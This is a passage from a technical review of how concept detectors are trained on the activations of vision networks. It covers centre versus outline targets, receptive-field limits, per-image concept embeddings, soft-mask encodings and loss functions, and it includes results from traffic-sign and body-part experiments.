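Schwalbe's thesis gives two further reasons to predict centres. When two instances of a concept overlap, an outline mask merges them into one region, but a map of centres can still show two peaks. Errors along a mask's border also carry over into any centre computed from it. Rabold and colleagues trained their detectors to mark centres because they needed to compare the positions of eyes, noses and mouths.

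Not every concept has a usable centre. According to the thesis, an elbow or a knee is only a rough centre for an arm or a leg, and it makes little sense to look for the centre of grass or sky. Predicting an outline is the natural choice for grass and sky, and their texture makes it comparatively easy.

Some methods produce a map of presence without being trained to find either presence or outline. *ConEx* (2026) starts from a concept vector with separate weights for each position, averages them across positions to get one weight per channel, and uses the averaged weights to compute a heatmap with values between 0 and 1. The heatmap is brighter where the network responds more strongly to the concept, and getting a border from it requires choosing a cut-off.

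### What limits an outline

Even if the answer at every position is right, the outline can't be finer than the map's resolution. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. For a square object 24 pixels wide and centred on one of these positions, the best mask made of whole 16-pixel cells marks only the central cell. It covers 256 of the object's 576 pixels, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.44. Marking the eight neighbouring cells as well covers the whole object but adds enough background to lower the IoU to 0.25.

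Upscaling can recover part of the loss. Net2Vec and its successors use bilinear interpolation, which makes the score change linearly between neighbouring positions, and the mask's border lies where the score crosses zero. If the central position scores 3 and its eight neighbours score −1, the score reaches zero 12 pixels from the centre horizontally and vertically, exactly at the object's edge. The mask still misses the corners, but the IoU rises to 0.72.

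This works only if the scores happen to have the right ratio, and interpolation can't restore details that the grid has lost, such as the gaps between fingers. Upscaling the activations first would not help, because interpolation and the detector's weighted sum are both linear and give the same score map in either order. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid upscaling by shrinking the labelled masks to the size of the map, so training uses no detail finer than the grid.

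Large receptive fields also blur the edges. In the same VGG16 layer, each field is 196 pixels wide, and the fields of two neighbouring positions share 180 of those pixels, or 92% of their width. Neighbouring positions on opposite sides of an object's edge therefore depend on almost the same part of the image. Their activations still differ, because pixels near the middle of the field usually have more influence, but the change across the edge can be gradual. A position just outside the object may have most of the object in its field and get a high score. A deeper layer therefore adds context but makes borders less precise.

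Small concepts are the hardest to locate. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares several concept bottleneck models, networks that predict named concepts and then use those predictions to classify the image. For labelled regions smaller than 1% of the image, three earlier models had hit rates between 38.8% and 52.1%. A new model that also trains on the labelled regions reached 83.8%. With the same architecture but without the region objectives, its agreement with the labels fell sharply. This suggests that training affects how much location information a network's activations retain, and a detector on frozen activations can't add what is missing.

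### Fitting one vector per image

Outlines can be poor because the layer lacks the necessary information or because one set of weights does not suit every image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023, revised 2025) separated these causes in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* by fitting a new 1 × 1 kernel to each image. They call the kernel's weights a local concept embedding, or LoCE.

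The procedure is close to Net2Vec's. For one image and one labelled mask, they resize the activations and the mask to 100 × 100, set all weights to zero, and adjust the weights over 50 rounds to fit the predicted soft mask to the label. They then compute the IoU on the same image. That score measures how well a weighted sum of the layer's channels can reproduce that mask, not how well the weights would work on other images.

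If $L(\mathbf{v};x)$ is the loss of weights $\mathbf{v}$ on image $x$, then

$$\sum_x \min_{\mathbf{v}} L(\mathbf{v};x)\;\le\;\min_{\mathbf{v}}\sum_x L(\mathbf{v};x).$$

The left side is the total loss when each image has its own vector, and the right side is the total loss with the best single vector. The left side can't be larger, because each image could use the single vector. The gap is the loss added by using one vector for all images.

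Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks on 19 concepts from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and 20 from PASCAL VOC, a simpler collection. They also used 165 images of capybaras, an animal absent from the networks' training data. The table gives the mean IoU in the worst and best layers tested.

| Network | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC | Capybaras |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (convolutional detector) | 0.54–0.69 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.76–0.87 |
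| MobileNetV3 (convolutional classifier) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.79–0.86 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional classifier) | 0.54–0.65 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.75–0.84 |
| DETR (transformer detector) | 0.64–0.75 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.83–0.91 |
| ViT (transformer classifier) | 0.52–0.66 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Swin (transformer classifier) | 0.03–0.61 | 0.06–0.67 | 0.13–0.84 |

Except in Swin, every layer contains enough information for a recognisable mask, but even weights fitted to a single image rarely reproduce the mask closely. The capybara pictures score highest because most are simple close-ups. Swin's early layers process the image in separate blocks, and in the first layer tested, 97% of the fits on MS COCO images failed completely.

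Resolution and receptive field both affect the results. In the early layers of convolutional networks, the predicted masks contain grainy specks, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute partly to small receptive fields. In the last layers of the classifiers, the IoU falls again, from 0.65 to 0.54 for EfficientNet and from 0.66 to 0.52 for ViT on MS COCO. They suggest this is because the grid is coarser and because classification doesn't require exact locations. Only the second reason can explain the drop in ViT, which keeps the same number of patches in every block. Small masks can also disappear when resized to a low working resolution. In one EfficientNet layer, 14.5% of the fits failed at 50 × 50 but 0.4% at 200 × 200.

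High scores on coarse maps need some caution. The last map of ResNet-50 has 49 positions and 2,048 channels. If the activation vectors at those positions are linearly independent, a linear model can fit any 49 scores, including those for a scrambled mask. This casts doubt on Mikriukov and colleagues' argument that a linear model is too simple to overfit, at least where channels outnumber positions. The same effect may contribute to the fall in IoU they observed in DETR, from 0.75 to 0.64, at a layer that condenses 2,048 channels into 256. They attribute the fall to lost information, but a fit with fewer weights would also do worse.

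In the shallower of the layers compared, the local vectors clearly outperformed Net2Vec's single vector. Averaging all the local vectors for a concept gave a global vector that did about as well as Net2Vec restricted to 16 channels, but worse than full Net2Vec. Averages over clusters of similar vectors matched or slightly exceeded full Net2Vec, although this comparison favored the clusters by using the best-matching one for each image.

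These clusters often corresponded to recognisable variants of the concept. The vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle and distant cars in the two object detectors, but only for near and middle cars in the four classifiers. "Truck" included vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and its vectors overlapped with those for cars and buses, partly because of labelling errors. A single vector has to average over all such variants. It also has to work against every background, whereas a local vector only has to separate, say, one cat from one sofa, so variety within the concept does not explain the whole gap.

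Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), found no such variants. They fitted local vectors for roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people in the deepest layer of three encoders trained on unlabelled street scenes. The concepts formed separate clusters, most clearly in an encoder trained to remove noise from images, but no encoder showed distinct groups within a concept. Paulke and colleagues had reduced the images to 128 × 256 pixels, which may have left distant cars too small for that layer to represent. This could explain why near and far cars did not form separate groups.

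The best encoder reached a silhouette score of 0.73, where the score measures how well clusters are separated and has a maximum of 1. The control, an untrained encoder with random weights, reached 0.43. Some of the clustering must therefore come from the images and the fitting procedure rather than from anything the network has learned.

### How large a kernel the digits needed

In the layer that Schwalbe and Schels used, a single position has a receptive field 18 pixels wide, and their 3 × 4 window covers 26 × 30 pixels. This is more than large enough for a digit of 12 × 18 pixels.

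Schwalbe reports in the thesis that no single position could distinguish a 3 from a 5, even though the theoretical receptive field of one position covers almost the whole digit. Positions are 4 pixels apart, so one of them lies within 2 pixels of the digit's centre in each direction, and its field misses at most two rows of the digit. The thesis attributes the failure to the effective receptive field, the part of the field whose pixels have a noticeable influence, which is often much smaller than the theoretical one. According to work by Luo and colleagues that the thesis cites, the effective field's width grows only with the square root of the network's depth, and more slowly still in networks with skip connections, which let information bypass layers.

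The available channels may also have been a problem. A receptive field can include the whole digit even if no channel responds to the digit's overall shape. A larger kernel can combine the parts by adding evidence for the top of a 3 from the upper positions to evidence for its bottom from the lower ones. A 1 × 1 kernel has to rely on combinations that the network has already computed.

From this experience, the thesis derives a rule for choosing the smallest kernel that, when scaled up by the ratio of image size to map size, is larger than the concept's typical bounding box in both directions. If the traffic-sign network uses no padding, its 48-pixel images shrink to an 8 × 8 map, so each position stands for 6 pixels, and the rule gives exactly 3 × 4.

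Schwalbe and Schels write that the larger window proved necessary, but the evidence for this is thin. Their published scores compare only training objectives, all with the same window.

### Body parts in larger networks

Schwalbe tested the idea on larger networks in 2021, using two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and the object detector Mask R-CNN, with 1 × 1 kernels for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. The images came from MS COCO, padded to a square and scaled to 224 × 224 pixels for the classifiers and 400 × 400 for Mask R-CNN. With Net2Vec's original training settings, detectors for object parts had a set IoU below 0.05, which a mask that marks every pixel can also achieve, so Schwalbe first changed the training procedure.

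MS COCO marks people's joints but not the outlines of their limbs. Schwalbe drew a line along each arm and leg, a dot for each eye, and dots at the wrists and ankles for the hands and feet. The width of these marks was 2.5% of the person's estimated height, or of the image height if no estimate was possible. The target for a leg was a stripe along its axis, so a good score shows that the detector found the leg but reveals little about how well it could trace the leg's edge.

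Schwalbe used the same joints to estimate how tall each person would appear in the image, assuming standard body proportions and a height of 1.7 metres. The largest of several estimates was kept, because a limb pointing towards the camera looks shorter than it is. The method worked for about 46% of the annotated people. The experiments used three size categories, defined by full body height relative to the image: "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33). Each body part had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples in every category.

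Most detectors worked best in later layers, and Mask R-CNN clearly outperformed the two classifiers. Detectors for hands and feet did poorly in the smaller networks, perhaps because dots at the wrist and ankle label them only roughly. The concept vectors reflected the anatomy, with "hand" similar to "arm" and "foot" similar to "leg", while "eye" differed most from the rest.

For later Mask R-CNN detectors of the same parts, Schwalbe's thesis lists set IoUs of 0.42 for eyes, 0.26 for legs, 0.25 for arms, 0.13 for ankles and 0.12 for wrists at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Eyes scored highest even though set IoU tends to penalise small objects. This fits the argument about windows, since an eye is small enough to lie entirely within the field of any position on it. Wrists and ankles scored lowest, however, so small size alone is not enough for a high score.

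Schwalbe first looked for a bias towards one size by training detectors on all sizes and testing them on each size category separately. The differences between categories were no larger than expected from the effect of small objects on set IoU. Detectors trained on only one category sometimes did worse on that category than detectors trained on all sizes, which suggests that the network represents near and distant body parts in partly the same way.

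The concept vectors support this. In the best layers, the vector for each size category had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 to the vector for all sizes, and "far" deviated most. Some similarity is unavoidable because the full training set includes the images of each category. A cosine of 0.7 is also an angle of about 46 degrees, so there can still be real differences between the vectors. No weighted combination of the three category vectors exceeded a similarity of 0.95 to the overall vector.

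These results are compatible with the groups of near and distant cars that Mikriukov and colleagues found. Vectors can share a general direction and still form clusters, and body parts may behave differently from cars. A vector trained on thousands of images also averages out differences that vectors for single images preserve.

For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe also trained detectors with adaptive kernels, whose size matched the expected size of the body part. As fractions of the person's height, the kernels were 0.3 high and 0.1 wide for a leg, 0.2 by 0.15 for an arm, 0.1 by 0.1 for a hand or foot, and 0.04 by 0.04 for an eye. They improved the results somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best, and Schwalbe concluded that they weren't necessary.

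This comparison is less informative in deep layers. Each position in VGG16's last convolutional layer corresponds to 16 pixels. For people in the middle of each size range, rounding up to whole positions gives a kernel of 5 × 2 (height by width) for a close leg but only 1 × 1 for an eye at any distance. Eight of the fifteen combinations of body part and size give a 1 × 1 kernel, which is the same as the standard one, so the adaptive kernel could not have done better in those cases.

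### Whether deeper layers supply the missing context

The two studies would agree if single positions in larger networks already had enough context. The recursion for receptive fields allows a rough check. If a person fills the height of a 224-pixel image, Schwalbe's proportions give a leg 67 pixels high. The last column shows the receptive field divided by the height of the concept.

| Layer | Concept height (px) | Cumulative stride (px) | Receptive field (px) | Ratio |
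|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign network, convolution 3 | 18 (digit) | 4 | 18 | 1.0 |
| AlexNet, convolution 1 | 67 (leg) | 4 | 11 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet, convolution 2 | 67 (leg) | 8 | 51 | 0.8 |
| AlexNet, convolution 3 | 67 (leg) | 16 | 99 | 1.5 |
| AlexNet, convolution 5 | 67 (leg) | 16 | 163 | 2.4 |
| VGG16, end of block 2 | 67 (leg) | 2 | 14 | 0.2 |
| VGG16, end of block 3 | 67 (leg) | 4 | 40 | 0.6 |
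| VGG16, end of block 4 | 67 (leg) | 8 | 92 | 1.4 |
| VGG16, end of block 5 | 67 (leg) | 16 | 196 | 2.9 |

A ratio of 1 is enough to cover the concept from its centre, and a ratio of about 2 also covers it from its edges. The later layers, where the body-part detectors generally did best, reach or exceed these values even for a large leg, and the ratios are higher for smaller parts and more distant people. Larger receptive fields can therefore explain why 1 × 1 kernels were enough. They would also explain why adaptive kernels rarely changed the best layer, since these kernels add the most context in early layers, where the network has not yet computed much of what the detector needs.

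Later layers probably provide better features as well as larger receptive fields. The thesis compares an early layer with a late one in DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The IoU rises from 0.12 to 0.42 for legs and from 0.10 to 0.35 for eyes, a factor of 3.5 in both cases. If a lack of context were the only problem in early layers, eyes should gain much less than legs.

The thesis also reports that small parts such as eyes and wrists tend to do best in earlier layers than arms and legs, as one would expect if each concept needed a receptive field matched to its size. But its results for Mask R-CNN are mixed. Eyes, ankles and legs all did best in the third block, and wrists and arms in the fourth.

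The tasks differed too. Distinguishing a 3 from a 5 requires seeing the part where they differ, while a piece of a trouser leg may be enough to recognise a leg. Schwalbe and Schels predicted the centres of digits that were all the same size, while the 2021 study predicted stripes and dots of many sizes. The larger receptive field is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but no experiment has isolated it. A cleaner test would train single-position digit detectors on a deeper traffic-sign network, which neither study did.

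Larger kernels have drawbacks that count against using them by default. Using one assumes that the concept varies little in size, which is true of digits on scaled traffic signs but not of pedestrians. Schwalbe's thesis notes that street scenes would need separate concepts for close, middle-distance and distant legs, each with its own labels and training. A larger kernel also has more weights to learn.

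Concept vectors from kernels of different shapes also can't be compared directly by cosine similarity, because they have different numbers of weights. Schwalbe could compare vectors for hands with vectors for arms, or for near people with distant ones, only because they all came from 1 × 1 kernels. The thesis therefore recommends 1 × 1 kernels wherever they work.

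## Writing the training target as a soft mask and choosing the loss

Training a kernel requires a target value at each map position and a loss that measures how far the kernel's output is from that target. The labelled mask supplies these values almost directly for an outline, but for a detector that marks the centre of a concept, the right target just beside the centre is less obvious.

### Why a single positive position trains badly

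The most literal target is 1 at the exact centre and 0 everywhere else, but a shared kernel can hardly fit it. The receptive fields of neighbouring positions largely overlap (in the traffic-sign network of Schwalbe and Schels, they share 14 of 18 pixels), so activations and scores tend to change gradually across the map. A kernel that responds strongly at the centre of a 3 also responds fairly strongly one step away, where the target is 0.

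With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score at a position is $m - t$, where $m$ is the prediction and $t$ the target. If the target is 1 at the centre and 0 at its eight neighbours, and the detector outputs 0.8 at all nine positions, the centre pushes the score up with a strength of 0.2, while the neighbours push it down with a combined strength of 6.4. All nine positions use the same weights, so the net effect is to lower the score. If the kernel couldn't distinguish the nine positions, its best output for each would be 1/9, or about 0.11.

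Imprecise labels make this worse. When a concept's centre lies midway between two map positions, moving the label by one pixel can move the 1 from one position to the other. Nearly identical activations then have opposite targets in different images.

### Overlap as a graded target

A graded target gives partial credit for near misses. Place the kernel's window at a map position and compare it with the region labelled as the concept. IoU encoding divides the overlap by the union, while intersection encoding uses only the overlap. With $K_{i,j}$ for the window centred at position $(i,j)$ and $Y$ for the labelled region, the two values are

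$$t^{\text{IoU}}_{i,j} = \frac{|K_{i,j}\cap Y|}{|K_{i,j}\cup Y|}, \qquad t^{\text{int}}_{i,j} = \frac{|K_{i,j}\cap Y|}{|K|}.$$

Schwalbe's thesis gives the intersection as a count. Dividing it by the window's area produces a share between 0 and 1, which is easier to compare with a threshold. The thesis also allows replacing the rectangular window with a typical shape of the concept, such as an oval for an eye.

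If a concept and a window are both 3 positions wide and 4 high, each covers 12 positions, so an overlap of $o$ leaves a union of $24 - o$. The table lists the nearest displacements and the thresholds that the share of the window exceeds.

| Displacement from the centre | Positions | Overlap | IoU | Share of window | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 |
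| One step vertically | 2 | 9 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| One step sideways | 2 | 8 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| One step diagonally | 4 | 6 | 6/18 = 0.33 | 0.50 | None |
| Two steps vertically | 2 | 6 | 6/18 = 0.33 | 0.50 | None |
| Two steps sideways | 2 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.33 | None |

A kernel that can't distinguish the centre from its eight neighbours now does best by outputting 0.50, the average of their nine IoU values, instead of 0.11. The target falls off faster sideways than vertically because the window is taller than it is wide.

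### Thresholds and lost instances

Intersection encoding usually ends with a threshold, which turns the graded values back into zeros and ones. In the worked grid, a threshold of 0.5 leaves five positive positions in a plus shape, or eleven if a share of exactly 0.5 also counts. A threshold of 0.7 leaves the centre and the positions directly above and below it, and 0.8 leaves only the centre, which brings back the original problem.

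A high threshold can also erase an instance completely. If the concept lies half a step off the grid in both directions, the best windows overlap it by 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75 positions, a share of 0.73. Four positions exceed 0.7, but none exceeds 0.8. Coarser maps need smaller windows, and the same misalignment reduces their share more. With a 2 × 2 window and concept, the best share is 0.56. Small instances have a similar problem, since a concept of 2 × 3 positions can fill at most half of a 3 × 4 window. The positions of an erased instance all become negative examples, so the detector learns to reject the concept. Rabold and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.5 for noses, 0.8 for mouths and 0.7 for eyes to avoid losing instances this way.

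The two encodings also behave differently when concepts vary in size or number. A concept twice as wide and twice as high as the window covers 48 positions, so its IoU can't exceed 12/48 = 0.25. The share of the window it covers is 1 at 20 positions, a plateau with no clear centre. If an image contains two separate instances and the union includes both, the IoU can't exceed 0.5 at either one, while the share still reaches 1 at each. Schwalbe therefore recommends IoU encoding only where each comparison area contains one instance of nearly constant size. Intersection encoding tolerates more variation but still merges instances that overlap heavily.

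### Heatmaps drawn from centre points

If the label records centre points, no overlap calculation is necessary. Schwalbe's thesis takes up an idea from CenterNet, an object detector by Zhou and colleagues, and draws a smooth bump around each centre $c_k$:

$$t_{i,j} = \max_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert (i,j) - c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma_k$ grows with the size of the object. With a width of one grid step, the target is 0.61 one step from the centre and 0.37 one step diagonally, close to the IoU values in the worked grid. Taking the maximum of overlapping bumps instead of their sum keeps the target at or below 1.

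A heatmap doesn't need a mask, and its resolution doesn't depend on the image's. For body parts without a labelled size, the thesis proposes estimating the person's height from the joints and multiplying it by a factor for each part. Very narrow bumps can still disappear between grid positions. If the centre is half a step from the nearest grid position in both directions, a bump one step wide peaks at 0.78 on the grid, while a bump 0.4 steps wide peaks at only 0.21.

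Schwalbe suggests three ways to train on such heatmaps: training the detector to reproduce the values, for example with squared error; using a pixel-wise classification loss that reduces the penalty near a centre; or first converting the heatmap to zeros and ones. Schwalbe tested only the last option thoroughly, using intersection encoding. For heatmaps, Schwalbe reports that a few outputs looked promising and leaves measurements to future work.

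### What the losses reward when few positions are positive

Let $N$ be the number of positions in a batch of images. The losses that concept researchers have compared most often are the following.

- Cross-entropy: $-\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[t\log m + (1-t)\log(1-m)\big]$
- Squared error: $\frac{1}{N}\sum (m-t)^2$
- Intersection loss, which has the same form as Net2Vec's: $-\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[(1-b)\,t\,m + b\,(1-t)(1-m)\big]$, where $b$ is 0.5 in the unweighted version and the average share of positive positions in the weighted one
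- Smooth set IoU loss: $1 - \dfrac{\sum tm + 1}{\sum (t + m - tm) + 1}$
- Dice loss: $1 - \dfrac{2\sum tm}{\sum t + \sum m}$

(Published versions of the intersection loss divide by the number of images instead of positions, which changes only the scale.)

Suppose each of 64 images has 64 positions, one of which is positive. A detector that outputs 0.01 everywhere does not locate the concept at all. Another that outputs 0.9 at the concept and 0.1 elsewhere separates the concept from the background well, but its background output is too high.

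| Loss | 0.01 everywhere | 0.9 at the concept, 0.1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Squared error | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Intersection, unweighted | −0.487 | −0.450 |
| Intersection, weighted | −0.015 | −0.028 |
| Smooth set IoU | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| Dice | 0.988 | 0.780 |

Cross-entropy and the unweighted intersection loss give a lower (better) score to the detector that has found nothing, because the 63 background positions in each image outweigh the single positive one. Smooth set IoU and Dice have no term for correctly predicted background, so a detector can't improve its score by correctly predicting empty positions.

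Training with cross-entropy can still separate the two groups. Lowering the second detector's bias until the loss is smallest gives outputs of about 0.43 at the concept and 0.009 elsewhere, and reduces the loss to 0.022. The detector then ranks the positions correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the concept. Squared error gives the useful detector in the table the lower loss, but its derivative includes the factor $m(1-m)$ from the sigmoid, which almost vanishes when $m$ is close to 0. Once training has pushed all outputs down, a missed concept therefore produces very little correction.

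### Which losses can use a graded target

Cross-entropy and squared error reach their minimum at a given position when $m = t$, so a target of 0.6 trains the detector to output 0.6. Schwalbe's thesis treats graded targets as interchangeable with "penalty reduction", a factor that shrinks the loss near the border of a concept, but the two differ for cross-entropy. Multiplying the loss at a background position by 0.3 leaves the best output at 0, whereas a target of 0.3 moves it to 0.3.

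The intersection loss is linear in $m$, with derivative $(b - t)/N$. It therefore pushes the output to 1 where the target is above $b$ and to 0 where the target is below $b$. In the unweighted version, $b$ is 0.5, so only the centre and its two vertical neighbours in the worked grid clearly count as positive. If $b$ is 0.1 in the weighted version, all 23 positions with an IoU above 0.1 count as positive.

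Smooth set IoU and Dice losses are also poorly suited to graded targets. *Jaccard Metric Losses* (Wang, Ning and Blaschko, 2023) proves this for the IoU loss on a single pixel, without the smoothing term. When the target is 0.5, the correct output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.67, while an output of 1 has a loss of only 0.5. *Dice Semimetric Losses* (2023) reports the same limitation for Dice. In the worked grid, the Dice loss is lowest when the detector outputs 1 at the eleven positions with an IoU of at least 0.33 and 0 everywhere else, so the detector reproduces a thresholded version of the target instead of its graded values.

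The repair that Wang and colleagues propose amounts to

$$1 - \frac{\sum \min(m,t)}{\sum \max(m,t)}.$$

This loss equals the usual one when targets are binary, and with graded targets it is zero only when every output matches its target. Adding it to cross-entropy typically raised the IoU of segmentation networks by more than 2% on three datasets. For one network, softening the labels near object borders added 0.48% with cross-entropy alone and 1.25% when training included the new loss. These were large networks trained to draw outlines, so the gain might not carry over to a linear kernel that marks centres.

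### The traffic-sign experiment

Schwalbe and Schels compared several of these combinations on their traffic-sign network, which distinguished 15 kinds of German sign with 98.2% accuracy. They trained the 3 × 4 kernel on the digits of five speed-limit signs. For each digit, the training and test sets combined all images containing it with a random sample of others, in a ratio of 7 to 3.

The signs look so uniform that the digit boxes could be set from fixed coordinates for each kind of sign, with no labelling by hand. A 3 on a 30 km/h sign therefore always has the same box in the scaled image. This is enough to compare training objectives, but not to test whether a detector would still find a digit that had moved.

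In half of the settings, Schwalbe and Schels first pretrained the kernel to classify cut-out windows, using equal numbers with and without the digit. It reached 91% accuracy before the main training began. The published scores cover only the digit "3". They are set IoUs averaged over ten runs, and a dash marks settings that were numerically unstable.

| Loss | Target | Weighted | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
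|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Plain | No | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Cross-entropy | Plain | Yes | – | – |
| Cross-entropy | IoU encoding | No | 0.421 | 0.050 |
| Cross-entropy | IoU encoding | Yes | – | 0.198 |
| Squared error | Plain | No | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Squared error | Plain | Yes | 0.223 | 0.099 |
| Intersection | Plain | No | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Intersection | Plain | Yes | 0.308 | 0.138 |
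| Intersection | IoU encoding | No | 0.305 | 0.011 |
| Intersection | IoU encoding | Yes | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| Smooth set IoU | Plain | No | 0.264 | 0.325 |

Pretraining had the largest effect. It raised the score for cross-entropy from 0.094 to 0.473, the best result overall, and the score for squared error from 0.025 to 0.423. Smooth set IoU did best without pretraining, at 0.325, and was the only loss that pretraining made worse. Schwalbe's thesis nevertheless states that pretraining improved every combination.

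The graded target didn't help plain cross-entropy, whose score fell from 0.473 to 0.421 with pretraining and from 0.094 to 0.050 without. The variance between runs was below 0.004 in each setting, so the standard deviation could be as high as 0.06, and drops of this size over ten runs may partly be chance. For the intersection loss, IoU encoding made almost no difference without weighting but raised the score from 0.308 to 0.386 with it. This fits the derivative $b - t$, because the low values around the centre count as positive only when $b$ is small. Cross-entropy with both weighting and IoU encoding reached 0.198 without pretraining, but the runs were too unstable to tell which of the two changes helped.

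The shortage of positive positions seems to explain why cross-entropy and squared error failed without pretraining, since pretraining on balanced windows removed most of the problem. Schwalbe and Schels instead attribute the failure to the fact that neither loss accounts for distance. Both penalise a false peak equally whether it lies one step from the true centre or on the other side of the sign. This explanation seems weaker because cross-entropy still failed with IoU encoding, which does account for distance.

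Slow training probably contributed as well. For a linear detector on frozen activations, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get stuck in an inferior minimum. Better starting weights can't lower the smallest achievable loss, but they can help the detector get closer to it in the available time. The gap between 0.094 and 0.473 therefore suggests that the kernels that started untrained were still far from their best weights when training stopped. According to Schwalbe's thesis, the 2020 study used Net2Vec's learning rate of 0.0001 and batch size of 64, both of which later proved inefficient. The table's ranking of the losses therefore applies to those settings, and longer or faster training might change it.

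### Enlarging the predictions before scoring

The scores also depend on how the outputs are processed before scoring. Each output represents the centre of a window, so a perfect detector marks only one position of a 3 × 4 concept. Compared directly with the concept's area, that output would have an IoU of 1/12, or 0.083. Schwalbe and Schels therefore scaled the outputs up to image size, enlarged each predicted pixel and added the results to estimate the digit's area.

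For smooth set IoU, Schwalbe and Schels also published scores without enlarging, computed on outputs converted to zeros and ones. Without enlarging, the score fell from 0.325 to 0.093 without pretraining and from 0.264 to 0.047 with it. They conclude that this loss mainly trains the detector to find pixels strictly inside the concept. However, any detector that marks only centres would show a similar drop, and Schwalbe and Schels don't report this comparison for the other losses.

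Enlarging also magnifies errors in the predictions. If the detector marks the centre and the positions directly above and below it, enlarging each to the full window gives an area of 3 × 6 positions, and the IoU is 12/18 = 0.67. If it also marks the positions to the left and right of the centre, the area grows to 26 positions and the IoU falls to 0.46.

### Later changes to the training

Schwalbe replaced weighted cross-entropy with the Dice loss for the 2021 body-part detectors. Computing the cross-entropy weight required a pass over the whole dataset before training, though Schwalbe also tried calculating it separately for each batch. Dice balances foreground and background without such a weight. The Dice score equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it ranks predictions in the same order as IoU.

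Schwalbe compared optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes as well as losses on AlexNet and VGG16. The most reliable combination was the Dice loss with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 8 images, and it needed at most five passes over the data. Rabold and colleagues kept some cross-entropy for pixel-wise accuracy, weighting Dice to cross-entropy 5 to 1.

A later comparison in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* used binary outline masks for five body parts in Mask R-CNN. The table gives the set IoU, averaged over the body parts, at a cut-off of 0.5 and at the best cut-off found on validation data. The last column gives the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and the share of correct predictions in any group when predictions are grouped by confidence.

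| Loss | Set IoU at 0.5 | Set IoU at best cut-off | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.146 |
| Dice | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.621 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.047 | 0.115 | 0.879 |

Dice did better at the standard cut-off, and cross-entropy did better once the cut-off was adjusted. This follows from the formulas, since Dice favours outputs near 0 or 1, while cross-entropy favours outputs that match the actual frequencies, which are low for small concepts. If the soft mask itself matters, for example as a confidence value in a logical rule, plain cross-entropy is the better choice. It also worked here without balanced pretraining, so its earlier failure evidently depended on the training settings and the task as well as on the loss.

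### Graded and centre-based targets in recent work

Many recent projects still train on hard masks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, do so with cross-entropy averaged over all positions. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding features of named concepts inside an image generator, counts a map position as part of the concept if the mask covers more than half of its pixels. This rule can erase instances, as a high intersection threshold does. On a grid with 16-pixel cells, a square 20 pixels wide centred on the corner between four cells covers only 39% of each, so the rule erases it even though it is larger than a cell.

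*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* keeps the partial coverage by averaging each mask down to the map's grid, so a half-covered cell has a value of 0.5. These values measure how much of a cell belongs to the concept, unlike the overlap values for windows around a centre. For birds, whose labels mark each part only with a point, the target is a square around that point. The square's side is a fraction of the longer side of the bird's bounding box, fixed for each part, from 0.12 for an eye to 0.32 for a wing.

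One of the losses in that work penalises low scores inside the region and high scores outside it, and balances the two groups as Net2Vec's loss does. Because of this balancing, if a concept covers 5% of the map, the best output for a half-covered cell is 0.95 instead of 0.5. The loss therefore treats borderline cells almost as if they were fully inside, even though the target is soft.

The ablations, with one run per setting, measured how often a 90 × 90 pixel window around the strongest response touched the labelled region. Without this loss, the rate fell from 83.6% to 79.3% for parts of everyday objects, from 98.4% to 97.1% for birds, and by less than one percentage point on the other four datasets. Removing a second loss, which matches the average features of a region to the right concept, had a larger effect, lowering the rate for object parts to 60.8%. The region labels clearly help,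 but no setting compared graded masks with hard ones, so it is unclear whether the gradation helps too.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained bird-concept detectors without any location target, using only image-level labels applied to the maximum score. When the labels described each individual image, the score peaked near the correct part in 59% of cases for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the leg. With labels shared by a whole species, the rate rose to 80% for the head and fell to 18% for the body.

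A centre can also serve as a target without a heatmap. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, trains a model on frozen features to produce an attention map for each bird part. The weights in each map add up to 1, and the loss grows with the distance between their weighted average position and the labelled point. The loss is therefore smaller for an error of one step than for an error of ten, a property Schwalbe and Schels found missing in cross-entropy. With location labels on well under 1% of the training images, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with labels on all of the images.

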